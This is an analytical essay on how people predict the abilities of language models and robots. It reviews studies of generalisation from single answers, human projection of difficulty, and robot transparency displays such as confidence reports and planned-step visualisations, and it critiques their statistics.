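A language model is a program that answers questions in ordinary text. Researchers can check whether it performs as people expect on a new question by asking it the question and marking the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected nearly 19,000 judgements about what one answer implies about another, to compare people's expectations with the performance of eight models.

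### When users choose the questions

Engineers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions. Let p(x) be the share of question x in the test, and let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if model f answers it correctly and 0 if not. The model's score is then

Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)).

But people who use a general-purpose model send it the questions they think it can handle, so the mix depends on what they believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues write this mix as h(x|f) and define the model's performance under human deployment as

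Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)).

In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user works out that the first model can only do arithmetic and sends it only arithmetic questions. She concludes that the second can do all of mathematics and sends it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the results are as follows.

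| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed test of all three kinds | 33% | 67% |
| Score on the questions the user sends | 100% | 67% |

The second model is strictly more capable, yet it performs worse in use. Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen with any two models where one correctly answers every question the other does, as long as the stronger model gets some question wrong and the weaker one gets some question right. The proof uses a hypothetical user who asks the stronger model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. It doesn't show that real users behave this way.

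The average also doesn't reflect how many questions each model answers. With 100 questions of each kind, the second model gives 200 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, while the first gives 100 correct answers and leaves the other 200 questions to the user. The user is better off with the first model only if a wrong answer harms her more than a correct one helps her.

### One answer and a revised estimate

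The user's mistake was to generalise wrongly from the answers she had seen. Vafa and colleagues call the rule people follow here the human generalization function, b(x|x′, f). It gives the probability that people assign to model f answering question x correctly after they have seen its answer to another question, x′. If b(x|f) is their estimate beforehand, the change in belief is

Δ = b(x|x′, f) − b(x|f).

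The researchers ran a survey on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting participants. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. They did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the survey never named a model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which contains tasks meant to be difficult for language models.

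In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most answers changed nobody's estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and over seven stages they drew most of their questions from the top tenth of its ranking. This produced 18,480 responses. For a final test set, they collected at least eight responses to each of 492 pairs and kept the majority verdict. Counting each verdict once brings the total to 18,972. The full data set contains far more belief changes than random pairs would produce, so the pilot better shows how rarely people generalise from one arbitrary question to another.

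### Which answers change people's minds

The program was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which the researchers trained further on the survey responses. It takes both questions and whether the first answer was correct, and predicts whether people will change their estimate for the second. Its AUC was 0.81, which means that BERT scores a question pair that changed people's estimates higher than one that didn't 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was correct reached an AUC of 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task reached 0.69.

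So people generalise in fairly regular ways that depend on what the questions are about. Law and colleagues found no such regularity in how trust in robots transferred between tasks, but they may have been looking at differences between individuals that a majority verdict removes. The AUC may also be too high, because Vafa and colleagues drew the test pairs from the top and bottom 1% of the program's own ranking, which left out the pairs hardest to predict.

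Errors changed beliefs more often than successes did. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one, which matches the pattern in the responses. This isn't necessarily a bias, because someone who expects a model to get 80% of questions right learns more from a surprising error than from an expected success. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate four times as much after an error as she raises it after a success, and people may not bother to report a small rise.

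The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter. BERT predicted that a correct answer to a simple question about colour would do little to raise people's confidence that the LLM could answer a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change their confidence. One participant explained a revised estimate by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

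### Is the strongest model the most misleading?

Vafa and colleagues then put 500 sampled pairs of questions to each of eight models. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe about the second question after seeing the model's answer to the first, and compared this belief, b, with the result, y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each pair earned

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

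High confidence earns points when the model is right, and low confidence earns points when it is wrong. The weight α sets how much the second case counts relative to the first. Relying on the model is worthwhile when the confidence b is at least α(1 − b), so each α represents a user who relies on it only when b reaches α/(1 + α). An α of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and an α of 99 gives 99%. The researchers rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. Five of the eight models appear here, with their size in billions of parameters where the paper gives it.

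| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when the penalty for mistakes was small and lowest when the penalty was largest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. GPT-4 probably does this because it gets more of the first questions right, so people see more successes and expect it to do better on other questions, including ones it will get wrong.

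The reversal is slight, though. GPT-4 still led at the 90% threshold, and at 99% it was only 0.013 behind Alpaca. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and GPT-4 gets fewer wrong, so its score depends on fewer of the 500 pairs. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. A second scoring method also ranked GPT-4 first at 50% and last at 99%, but it used the same estimated beliefs.

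It is also unclear how much harm the low scores represent. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 imply that, on average, people would give either model a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. A user who insists on 99% certainty wouldn't rely on a model she rated at 60%, so she would be at risk only on questions where her confidence was far above that average.

GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold needs similar care, because a more accurate model can score higher even if people can't predict which questions it will get wrong. If people gave every model a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, a model that got half of them right would score 0.50 and one that got 80% right would score 0.56.

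The comparison is weaker evidence than the survey itself because it relies on a program's estimate of what people believe after seeing one answer from a model they couldn't identify. Real users usually know which model they are using and see many of its answers. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that they studied people in aggregate and tested inferences from only one answer at a time, and that people may generalise differently as they learn more about language models.

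### Failures that people did not expect

Some individual cases are more persuasive than the overall scores. In each of the following, survey participants who saw the larger Llama-2 model's first answer became more confident about a second question, which the model then got wrong. It correctly worked out how much of each extra dollar a household spends, but failed a basic arithmetic question. It kept track of three football players swapping positions, but failed a nearly identical puzzle. It answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy, but couldn't tell whether the character who had done something clearly wrong was the one who stabbed a man or the one who took away his son's games.

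A person who knew Hume's view of morality would almost certainly get the stabbing question right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the same problem and calls it "potemkin understanding", a term from a 2025 paper by Mancoridis and colleagues. For example, a model may define "metaphor" correctly and then fail to recognise a metaphor.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small comparison between people and models, using questions on school chemistry and logical deduction. They told participants that the answers came from either people or AI systems, but not which. Participants' confidence matched actual accuracy better when the answers came from people. Because participants could not tell the two apart, the difference probably came from how abilities go together in people and in models, not from beliefs about AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025)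 cites this as showing that people predict humans well and language models poorly. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a test that covered two topics and had only 15 people supplying the human answers.

### Judging a machine by what people find hard

The participant who mentioned "an easy question" presumably meant one that is easy for people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI as they would someone taking an exam, assuming that it has a single level of ability in a subject and that each question has a single level of difficulty.

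Suppose, with invented figures, that strong students fail an easy question 2% of the time and weak students fail it 20% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that a student is weak by 10. If strong students fail a hard question 50% of the time and weak students fail it 80% of the time, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.6. By the same logic, success on a hard question is better evidence of strength than success on an easy one.

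This is sensible reasoning about students. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that it goes wrong when people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI, which they call human projection. In their model, the difficulty that a person perceives is

λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A,

where δ_H is the task's difficulty for humans, δ_A is its difficulty for the AI, and λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

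One study compared ChatGPT's performance with people's predictions on 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from TIMSS, an international school assessment. It measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, in its August 2023 version, answered 82% of the questions correctly, and its success was almost unrelated to their difficulty for people. The 911 participants who estimated its chances of answering correctly gave it about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

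Participants also learned from single results as the exam model predicts. They estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering a hard question correctly, saw its result on another question, and revised the estimate. According to the published regression, a success on one of the hardest questions raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on one of the hardest questions lowered it by about 5 points less than a failure on one of the easiest.

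How hard a task is for humans can be a reasonable guide for someone who doesn't know which tasks are hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that it is useless for every system, and they warn that their ChatGPT results come from an older model. The exam model may also explain why people changed their beliefs for so few random pairs of questions in the survey by Vafa and colleagues. People see ability in mathematics as related to ability in physics but not in literature, so an answer in one subject affects only some of their expectations about other subjects.

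### All or nothing

A person who thinks of ability as a single quantity will struggle to use an AI for only some tasks. If the AI beats humans at hard problems, she infers that it has more ability and should beat them at easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, under full projection, using the AI for only one of two kinds of task is never a stable choice, even when it is the best one. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this.

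To test the prediction, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI, and showed them whether each choice succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then decided who should handle ten more problems of each kind.

Half of the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo, and the others worked with the same AI described as a black box. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was to use the AI only for the hard problems, and 55% of the Morgan group did this, compared with 73% of the black-box group. The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in over-reliance remained after controlling for this.

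Páez worried that making a robot easier to read as a mind could make people worse at understanding it, and this experiment gives his worry some support. However, using the AI for everything was only modestly worse than the best choice. It would solve about 13.2 of the 20 final problems on average, compared with 14.4. In an earlier and larger sample, the black box reduced over-reliance but didn't lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that many of those participants had misjudged which problems humans found hard, so they labelled the problems by school level in the second sample.

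### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux found a related effect with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions by picking from answers that people have checked. When Dewey fails, it gives a good answer to the wrong question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on baby food. Neither helps her, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

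The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey and then two useless ones. One group saw useless answers based on misunderstandings that other parents had rated as reasonable for a human, while the other group saw less reasonable misunderstandings. After the failures, estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further in the second group, and trust fell 75% further. Offered a link to either the chatbot or a list of articles, 49% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. Only about 15 people in the first group and 6 in the second went on to use it.

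Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so the difference in their estimates can't reflect a difference in its accuracy. In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers training a model could take account of which errors damage trust most. This might keep more people using a good system, but it would help them predict the system only if its remaining failures came where they expected. Removing the strangest errors could also hide a useful warning that the system doesn't work the way a person does.

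### Ten answers instead of one

Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies with much stronger ones, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the survey by Vafa and colleagues with current models. A repeat would probably need new questions, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many common tests as outdated. The same report still calls AI capabilities "jagged", meaning that they vary widely between tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn success into failure. The tasks that models fail at have changed since 2024, but users still have to find out which ones they are.

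The closest recent experiment found less evidence that people react badly to errors on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, always on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A random price decided whether they got to use it, so their best strategy was to bid what using it was worth to them. Someone who expected a 60% chance of success and ignored the effort involved should bid 30 cents.

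Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The tool's observed success rate fell 40 points, from 90% to 50%, but the fall in bids matched only a 12-point drop in expected success. This resembles the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues measured. However, participants had to write the descriptions themselves, so their bids also reflected confidence in their own skill.

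People bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Ratings of how well people expected AI to perform fell more after errors on simple diagrams, but the evidence was modest (p = 0.036 on what appears to be a one-sided test). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

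This finding doesn't necessarily contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, whose participants revised their estimates of ChatGPT after seeing a single result. Someone who has seen ten attempts and a summary of the errors has less need to guess performance from how hard people find a task. Anthis and colleagues also distinguish whether a tool fails where people expect it to from how clearly people can see where it fails. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people readily rely on it because they know what it can do. In the diagram experiment, both patterns of error were about equally easy to notice.

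Average bids can't show whether participants learned those patterns. Someone who realised that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones. Her average bid could then match that of someone who had learned only how often the tool failed.

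## Experiments that show people a robot's inner state

The people who watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams had to work out for themselves where it failed. Designers can make this easier by having a system report or display part of its inner state. In the three-car example, no number of short gaps could settle the forecast, but knowing that the car was capable would have. This works only if the report is accurate and the person making the forecast can tell what follows from it.

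Many studies of robots' reports about their inner state ask people how much they trust the robot. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* varied how well a robot explained itself, how easily people could read its intentions and how predictable it was. All three affected people's trust in its performance, but predictability had no significant effect on their moral trust. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) advises researchers to combine a trust scale with a measure of behaviour, such as how often people rely on the robot. Even together, these measures can miss what matters in a new situation, because a person can trust and rely on a robot more without getting better at telling when it will fail. Researchers can learn more by checking whether people make the right decision, or whether they can say what the robot will do next.

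### A scout robot that reports its confidence

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, measured people's decisions as well as their trust in a robot. They built an online game in which a person and a simulated robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building for gunmen and dangerous chemicals and reports whether it is safe. The person then decides whether to put on protective gear, which takes time. If she enters a dangerous building without it, she dies in the game and the team has to search the whole town again.

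The robot chooses what to do by solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of planning when some facts are hidden. It gives each hidden fact a probability, such as a 33% chance of chemicals in the farm supply store, and updates that probability after each sensor reading. It works out the likely results of declaring the building safe or dangerous and picks the one with the higher expected reward. The reward weighs the teammate's health against the time the mission takes.

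Because all of these quantities are explicit, a program can insert any of them into a ready-made sentence, such as how often the robot's image processing misses gunmen or how much time the teammate would lose by following its advice. Wang and colleagues tested only two kinds of explanation. Some robots added their confidence to the verdict, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment". Others listed what their chemical sensor, camera and microphone had picked up. The remaining robots gave only the verdict. None of the robots revealed how they weighed the teammate's safety against time, so the experiment can't show what people gain from knowing a robot's objective.

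Half of the robots were always right. The rest had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. Wang and colleagues give the error rate as 16.7%. They recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, each of whom played three missions with one robot, and analysed the results of 140. The people who worked with a faulty robot had these average results:

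| The faulty robot gave | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a verdict | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Verdict and confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Verdict and sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |

Both explanations significantly improved trust, decisions and missions. The differences in how often people followed the advice were not statistically significant.

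Someone who always obeyed the faulty robot would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard only the verdict did worse because they often overruled the robot when it was right. If errors made up 16.7% of the advice in every group, the averages imply that these people overruled about 43% of the wrong verdicts and 22% of the right ones. People who received confidence reports overruled about 72% of the wrong verdicts and 4% of the right ones. These figures are rough because teams that died had to repeat buildings and may have seen more errors, but they suggest that the explanations helped mainly by showing people which verdicts to doubt.

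With the robots that were always right, neither explanation made a significant difference. Trust in those robots was 6.39 without an explanation and 6.18 with confidence reports. So people who heard only verdicts trusted the reliable robot about 2 points more than the faulty one, while people who heard confidence reports trusted the two almost equally. On the questionnaire alone, the similar trust looks like a failure of calibration, because one robot had a broken camera and the other never made a mistake.

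Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people's greater trust in the faulty robot may seem problematic. They suggest that its explanations made it more useful, and the participants' decisions support this. A person can reasonably give a robot a high overall rating if she has learned to ignore its doubtful verdicts. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has become more specific. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and others, in which people received an explanation before they started working with an automated aid. That explanation was not designed to help people identify the aid's errors, so it served more as an excuse for those errors.

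### What a confidence report leaves out

The confidence reports were useful because the robot had sensors besides its camera. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone could still pick up an unfriendly conversation, and this conflict lowered the robot's confidence. If the gunmen had kept quiet, nothing would have lowered it. A person who had learned to ignore any verdict below 75% confidence would then have trusted the robot's verdict and walked in without protection.

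The sensor readings give her a better chance in this new situation. After a few missions, she may notice that the robot's errors come from its camera. She can then predict that the robot will still be good at finding chemicals, but that she shouldn't rely on it to find silent gunmen. Wang and colleagues point out that confidence reports don't show which sensor is at fault.

People who heard the confidence reports nevertheless felt that they understood how the robot made decisions. They rated their understanding at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.71 for people who heard sensor readings from the same faulty robot and 3.66 for those who heard only its verdicts. Among people who heard no explanation, the highest score was 5.82, from those whose robot was always right. They had learned nothing about how it worked, so they may have taken its success as a sign that they understood it.

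Wang and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's understanding was correct, and they list this as a limitation. They suggest that a future study could ask people to choose between chemical protection and body armour. That would be a good test of prediction, because a person who knows that the camera is broken would choose body armour even when the robot reports no gunmen.

The benefit to trust may also be temporary. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that an explanation affected people's trust at first, but after several trials, people who had received one trusted the robot no more than people who hadn't. The researchers detected these changes by giving participants a second task to do while they supervised the robot, but the changes did not appear in participants' survey answers. A short experiment with a questionnaire could therefore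 overstate how much an explanation matters to someone who uses a robot every day.

### Warnings before a failure

A confidence report is most useful when it comes early enough for a person to act. LeMasurier and colleagues (2024) compared robots that explain a failure after it happens with robots that predict a problem and explain it in advance. People trusted the second kind more, thought them more intelligent, and found their explanations more timely and easier to understand. These are all ratings, so they don't show whether people intervened at the right moments.

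A robot can also give a warning without words, for instance with a gesture. In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues note that robots can show where they are going by how they move or by projecting their path on the floor, but that it is harder to show what they can do this way. They suggest that a robot could reveal some of its limits by trying and failing, or by saying that it can't do something.

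The value of a warning gesture depends on how much more often it comes before failures than before successes. Suppose a kitchen robot drops one glass in five, and its arm hesitates before 80% of the drops and 10% of the successful lifts. A person who sees the arm hesitate can raise her estimate of the chance of a drop from 20% to about 67% and put a hand under the glass. If the arm doesn't hesitate, she can lower her estimate to about 5%. If the arm hesitated before every lift, it might look careful, but her estimate should stay at 20%.

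Such a gesture could help when the person has never seen the robot lift a particular object, because she doesn't need to judge for herself how hard it is to hold. But she must have learned what the hesitation means, and the robot must recognise its own limits with the new object. For example, a robot that mistakes a wet glass for a dry one won't hesitate.

### The plan and the forces in a robot's grip

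The clearest test of prediction comes from *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019). Their robot learned to open medicine bottles from 64 human demonstrations, recorded with a glove full of force sensors. Some of the bottles had safety locks that open only if the person pushes or pinches the cap. These actions are hard to see on camera, because a hand pushing a cap looks much like one resting on it.

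The robot combined two models. One was a grammar of actions, a set of probabilistic rules about which sequences of steps open a bottle, such as approach, grasp, push, twist and pull. The other was a neural network that used the forces on the gripper to predict what a human demonstrator would do next. The robot opened significantly more bottles with both models than with either alone.

Edmonds and colleagues randomly assigned 150 people to five groups. Everyone watched one video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing to open the same bottle. One group saw only the videos. A second also saw the steps the robot had planned with its grammar, displayed as it moved. A third also saw a picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force increased, and a fourth saw both displays. The last group read a short summary after each video that explained the robot's success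 or failure by listing its key actions, such as pushing and twisting the cap three times.

Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. After that, they watched a new attempt on the same bottle, without any display or summary, and repeatedly chose the robot's next action from eight options. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

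| Shown with the videos | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Planned steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Planned steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time, so people learned a good deal from two videos alone. Seeing the planned steps raised both trust and prediction accuracy. The text summary improved prediction accuracy by 11 percentage points (p = 0.036) but did not raise trust, which was slightly lower than in the group that saw only the videos. The trust ratings alone would not have shown that the summary helped people predict the robot nearly as well as the planned steps did.

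Edmonds and colleagues play down this difference because they treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, assuming that people trust a robot more when they can predict it better. But a person who understands why the robot failed may correctly predict that it will twist the cap without pushing hard enough, and that prediction would be a reason not to give it the bottle.

We also can't tell from the study which group's trust was best calibrated. Everyone had seen the robot succeed once and fail once, and the groups that saw the planned steps rated it about 10 points higher than the group that saw only the videos. The researchers had measured how often the robot succeeded in 31 attempts at each bottle, but they were looking for explanations that raise trust and did not compare the ratings with those success rates.

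Five groups allow ten comparisons on each measure, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The two groups that saw the planned steps made better predictions, and only these differences pass this test (p = 0.002 and p = 0.004). The paper is about enhancing trust, but none of the differences in trust pass, and neither does the benefit of the text summary.

### Why the force display helped so little

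The force display gave people information that the videos lacked and that the robot depended on to open the bottle with the pinch lock. But people who saw only the forces did not predict significantly better than people who saw nothing extra, and adding the forces to the planned steps changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that information at this level may be too tedious to follow.

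To use the force display, a viewer would have to know that a red palm means pushing and that the robot usually twists after it pushes. With the display of planned steps, she didn't have to work this out. An accurate view of a robot's inner state is therefore not enough if a person can't tell from it what the robot will do. The force display might be much more useful to an engineer who wants to know why the gripper slipped.

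The planned steps had another advantage because they appeared as actions, and the test asked people to choose from a list of actions. People who had watched each step appear while the robot carried it out had practised telling the actions apart, which may explain some of their lead.

The experiment was also an easy test of whether people could predict what the robot would do in a new situation. The robot faced bottles it had not seen in training, but the participants predicted a new attempt at a bottle they had already watched, not what the robot would do with a different lock. The grammar could help people predict that, because it covers several kinds of bottle and shows where the robot might pinch instead of push. A list of the steps for one bottle would help much less.

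In an article for *The Conversation*, Edmonds and Zhu write that future research needs to move from "I trust the robot to do X" to "I trust the robot". The delegation experiments are a reason to be wary of this goal, because a robot that is good at opening bottles may be bad at counting pills.

### The drives behind a search robot's behaviour

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, studied people who come across a robot without any training or warning. Their robot was a small, cheap vehicle on tracks that searches an area for humans, as a larger one might after a building collapse. Six "drives" control it, each with a priority and a condition that sets it off. From the highest priority to the lowest, they are:

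- **Sleep**: shut down for a fixed time to save the battery. Its priority starts very low and rises steadily until the robot has slept. The robot sleeps only near an obstacle, so that nobody trips over it in the open, and never while it is confirming that it has found a human.
- **Protect motors**: stop, signal for help and wait if the motors draw too much current.
- **Moving so look**: scan for obstacles whenever the robot is moving.
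- **Detect human**: if a sensor picks up body heat, move about and flash coloured lights to encourage the person to move, which confirms that someone is there.
- **Emergency avoid**: back up and turn when something is too close.
- **Roam**: explore, steering around obstacles.

An observer who sees only the robot's movements could easily misread it. If it has stopped beside a wall, it may be asleep and will drive off by itself after a while. It may also have stopped to protect its motors, and will then stay there until someone frees it. A bystander should help only in the second case.

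Wortham and colleagues made a display that shows the drives as a diagram and highlights the active ones. In an online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot in a pen with a researcher. For 23 of them, the video included the display, with no explanation. Participants then described in their own words what the robot was trying to do, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. A researcher who didn't know which video each person had seen scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. The researchers dropped one question as ambiguous, which left a maximum score of 6.

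People who saw only the robot scored 1.86 on average, while those who also saw the display scored 3.39 (p = 0.0065), still only a little over half of the available points. Many participants had inaccurate ideas about the robot, and often thought its aims and abilities were far more complex than they were.

When asked whether they understood the robot's objective, 68% of participants who saw only the robot said yes, compared with 74% of those who saw the display. The display raised the accuracy of people's accounts by more than 80% but hardly changed how many thought they understood. A questionnaire about felt understanding alone would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

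The display also raised the share of people who said the robot was "thinking" from 36% to 65%, without changing how intelligent they thought it was. This is some evidence against Páez's expectation that showing people a robot's real internal states makes it harder to see as a mind, although calling a robot "thinking" is a weak sign that someone attributes a human-like mind to it.

Wortham and colleagues repeated the experiment with 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol, who watched the robot in person. The researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others. As in the online experiment, participants who could see the display gave significantly more accurate answers (p = 0.0013). Visitors didn't choose whether to see the display, but the two groups came at different times, so the researchers had less control over who was in each group than they had online.

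These experiments measured understanding, which is closer to prediction than trust is. But people explained behaviour they had already seen, and the labels on the display gave them part of the answer. Someone who reads "Detect human" can write that the robot is looking for humans without knowing what it will do next. To test prediction, the researchers could have asked whether a robot that hadn't slept for a long time would stop in the middle of an open floor. A person who knew the conditions for sleeping would say no, even if she had only seen the robot stop beside walls.

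A screen isn't always practical, so Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot announce its choice of behaviour aloud. They report that this also improved people's understanding significantly, by an amount comparable to the improvement from a screen. The benefit seems to come from the information about the robot's choices, whether people see it or hear it.

### What the robot has perceived

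A person can know a robot's objective and still predict its behavior wrongly, as when a passenger knows that a car is cautious but not that it has failed to detect a cyclist. Thellman and Ziemke (2021), in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, argue that to explain a robot's behavior, people must be able to tell what its perception leads it to believe about nearby objects and events. Most people don't understand robots' perceptual systems well enough to do this reliably, which also makes it hard to communicate and interact with robots.

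We can tell with little effort roughly what another person perceives, because we can see where they are looking and we know what people can generally see and hear. Robots differ from one another much more than people do. One may detect a person behind it in the dark but miss a glass door in front of it. Another may have large painted eyes but do all its sensing with a laser scanner near the floor.

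Suppose a delivery robot stops for 99% of the people it detects and for nobody else. A pedestrian who knows this still can't say whether it will stop for her. If she is sure it has detected her, she should put the chance at 99%. But if its sensors detect only 60% of people who approach from her direction, the true chance is about 59%. More evidence about how reliably the robot stops for people it has detected would not close this gap, because she still wouldn't know whether it has detected her.

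Thellman and Ziemke's argument is mainly conceptual, but the scout robot experiment provides some evidence that reporting perceptions helps. When that robot listed its sensor readings, people could compare the camera's readings with the microphone's, and they made better decisions. The comparison helped because the readings sometimes conflicted. A robot could report "my camera has detected no gunmen" whether the building is empty or the camera is broken, so a person who hears only that report knows what the robot believes but not whether the belief is true.

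Displays of what a robot has understood can also be comforting in themselves. *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange of explicit information in human–robot cooperation* compared displays of a system's state while people worked with a robot. Users mostly said the displays helped them understand the situation, and one wrote that they needed visual information "to be sure the system is understanding me and to feel safe". The trust findings came from users' comments. To test whether the displays helped people detect misunderstandings, the researchers would have had to let the system misread an instruction and record who noticed.

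### Appearance as a misleading display

People also draw conclusions about a robot's inner state from features its designers added for other reasons. Malle and colleagues describe how this happens with gaze. A person who looks at the object someone is talking about is usually following the conversation. A simple algorithm can make a robot move its gaze in the same way without any understanding of what was said, but people who interact with the robot still tend to take its gaze as a sign that it understands their instructions.

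People's expectations of a robot depend on its physical features. In research that Malle and colleagues review, people tended to think that a robot with a torso, arms and fingers could do things such as perceive, learn and communicate. Eyelashes, skin and clothes led them to expect feelings and a sense of right and wrong. Other studies found that people rely more on a humanoid robot than on a mechanical-looking one, and take its advice more readily.

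Malle and colleagues think that trust of this kind is currently unjustified, because the cues aren't reliable evidence of the abilities. A manufacturer can put eyelashes on a robot that has no moral judgement. Some visible features are informative, though. A robot without hands won't pick up a glass, but a robot with hands might still break it.

As with language models, people assume that a robot with one skill has the others that go with it in humans. Malle and colleagues give the example of a robot that can entertain or tutor a child but can't recognise that the child is choking on a toy. They also mention a robot that asks "How are you?" but can't answer the same question. That failure would alert people to the robot's limits, but robots that run on current language models can answer easily. A fluent conversation with such a robot still gives a parent no evidence about whether it would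 notice the choking.

Malle and colleagues doubt that telling people what a robot can and can't do is enough. Manufacturers have reasons to present their products favourably, and few users read manuals. Even users who are told may not act on the information, because eyes, speech and self-propelled movement give such a strong impression of a mind. In one study they cite, researchers showed children that a robot was a machine, and the children still treated it as socially as they had before. A robot that talks about its own limits may also interrupt the task or make people suspect that something has gone wrong.

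This pessimism may go too far for decisions that matter. The children's social behaviour doesn't reveal what they thought the robot could do, and a person can say "please" to a machine while checking everything it does. The participants who worked with the scout robot did use what it told them about its confidence. They had a clear reason to, because a mistake would kill their character and delay them. Malle and colleagues themselves leave open whether explicit information can ever correct a user's mistaken mental model, and they treat this as a question experiments could settle.

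### A robot that talks to itself

Speech can inform people about a robot's inner state or merely suggest that it has one. In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2021), a robot talked to itself aloud while it helped people set a virtual table on a tablet. The robot followed rules of etiquette about where each utensil goes. If a participant asked it to put the knife on the wrong side, it asked itself aloud whether the participant didn't know the rule or was testing it, then asked whether the participant really wanted to break the rule. The researchers marked the robot's speech to itself by changing its voice and the colour of its lights.

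They argued that this self-talk would help people understand and predict the robot, but they measured only impressions. Twenty-seven volunteers filled in questionnaires before the session and again 15 days after the first round. Their average trust score rose from 65.7 to 68.9, a barely statistically significant difference. Ratings of how human-like the robot seemed rose much more clearly, from 2.70 to 3.31 out of 5, while ratings of how safe it seemed didn't change.

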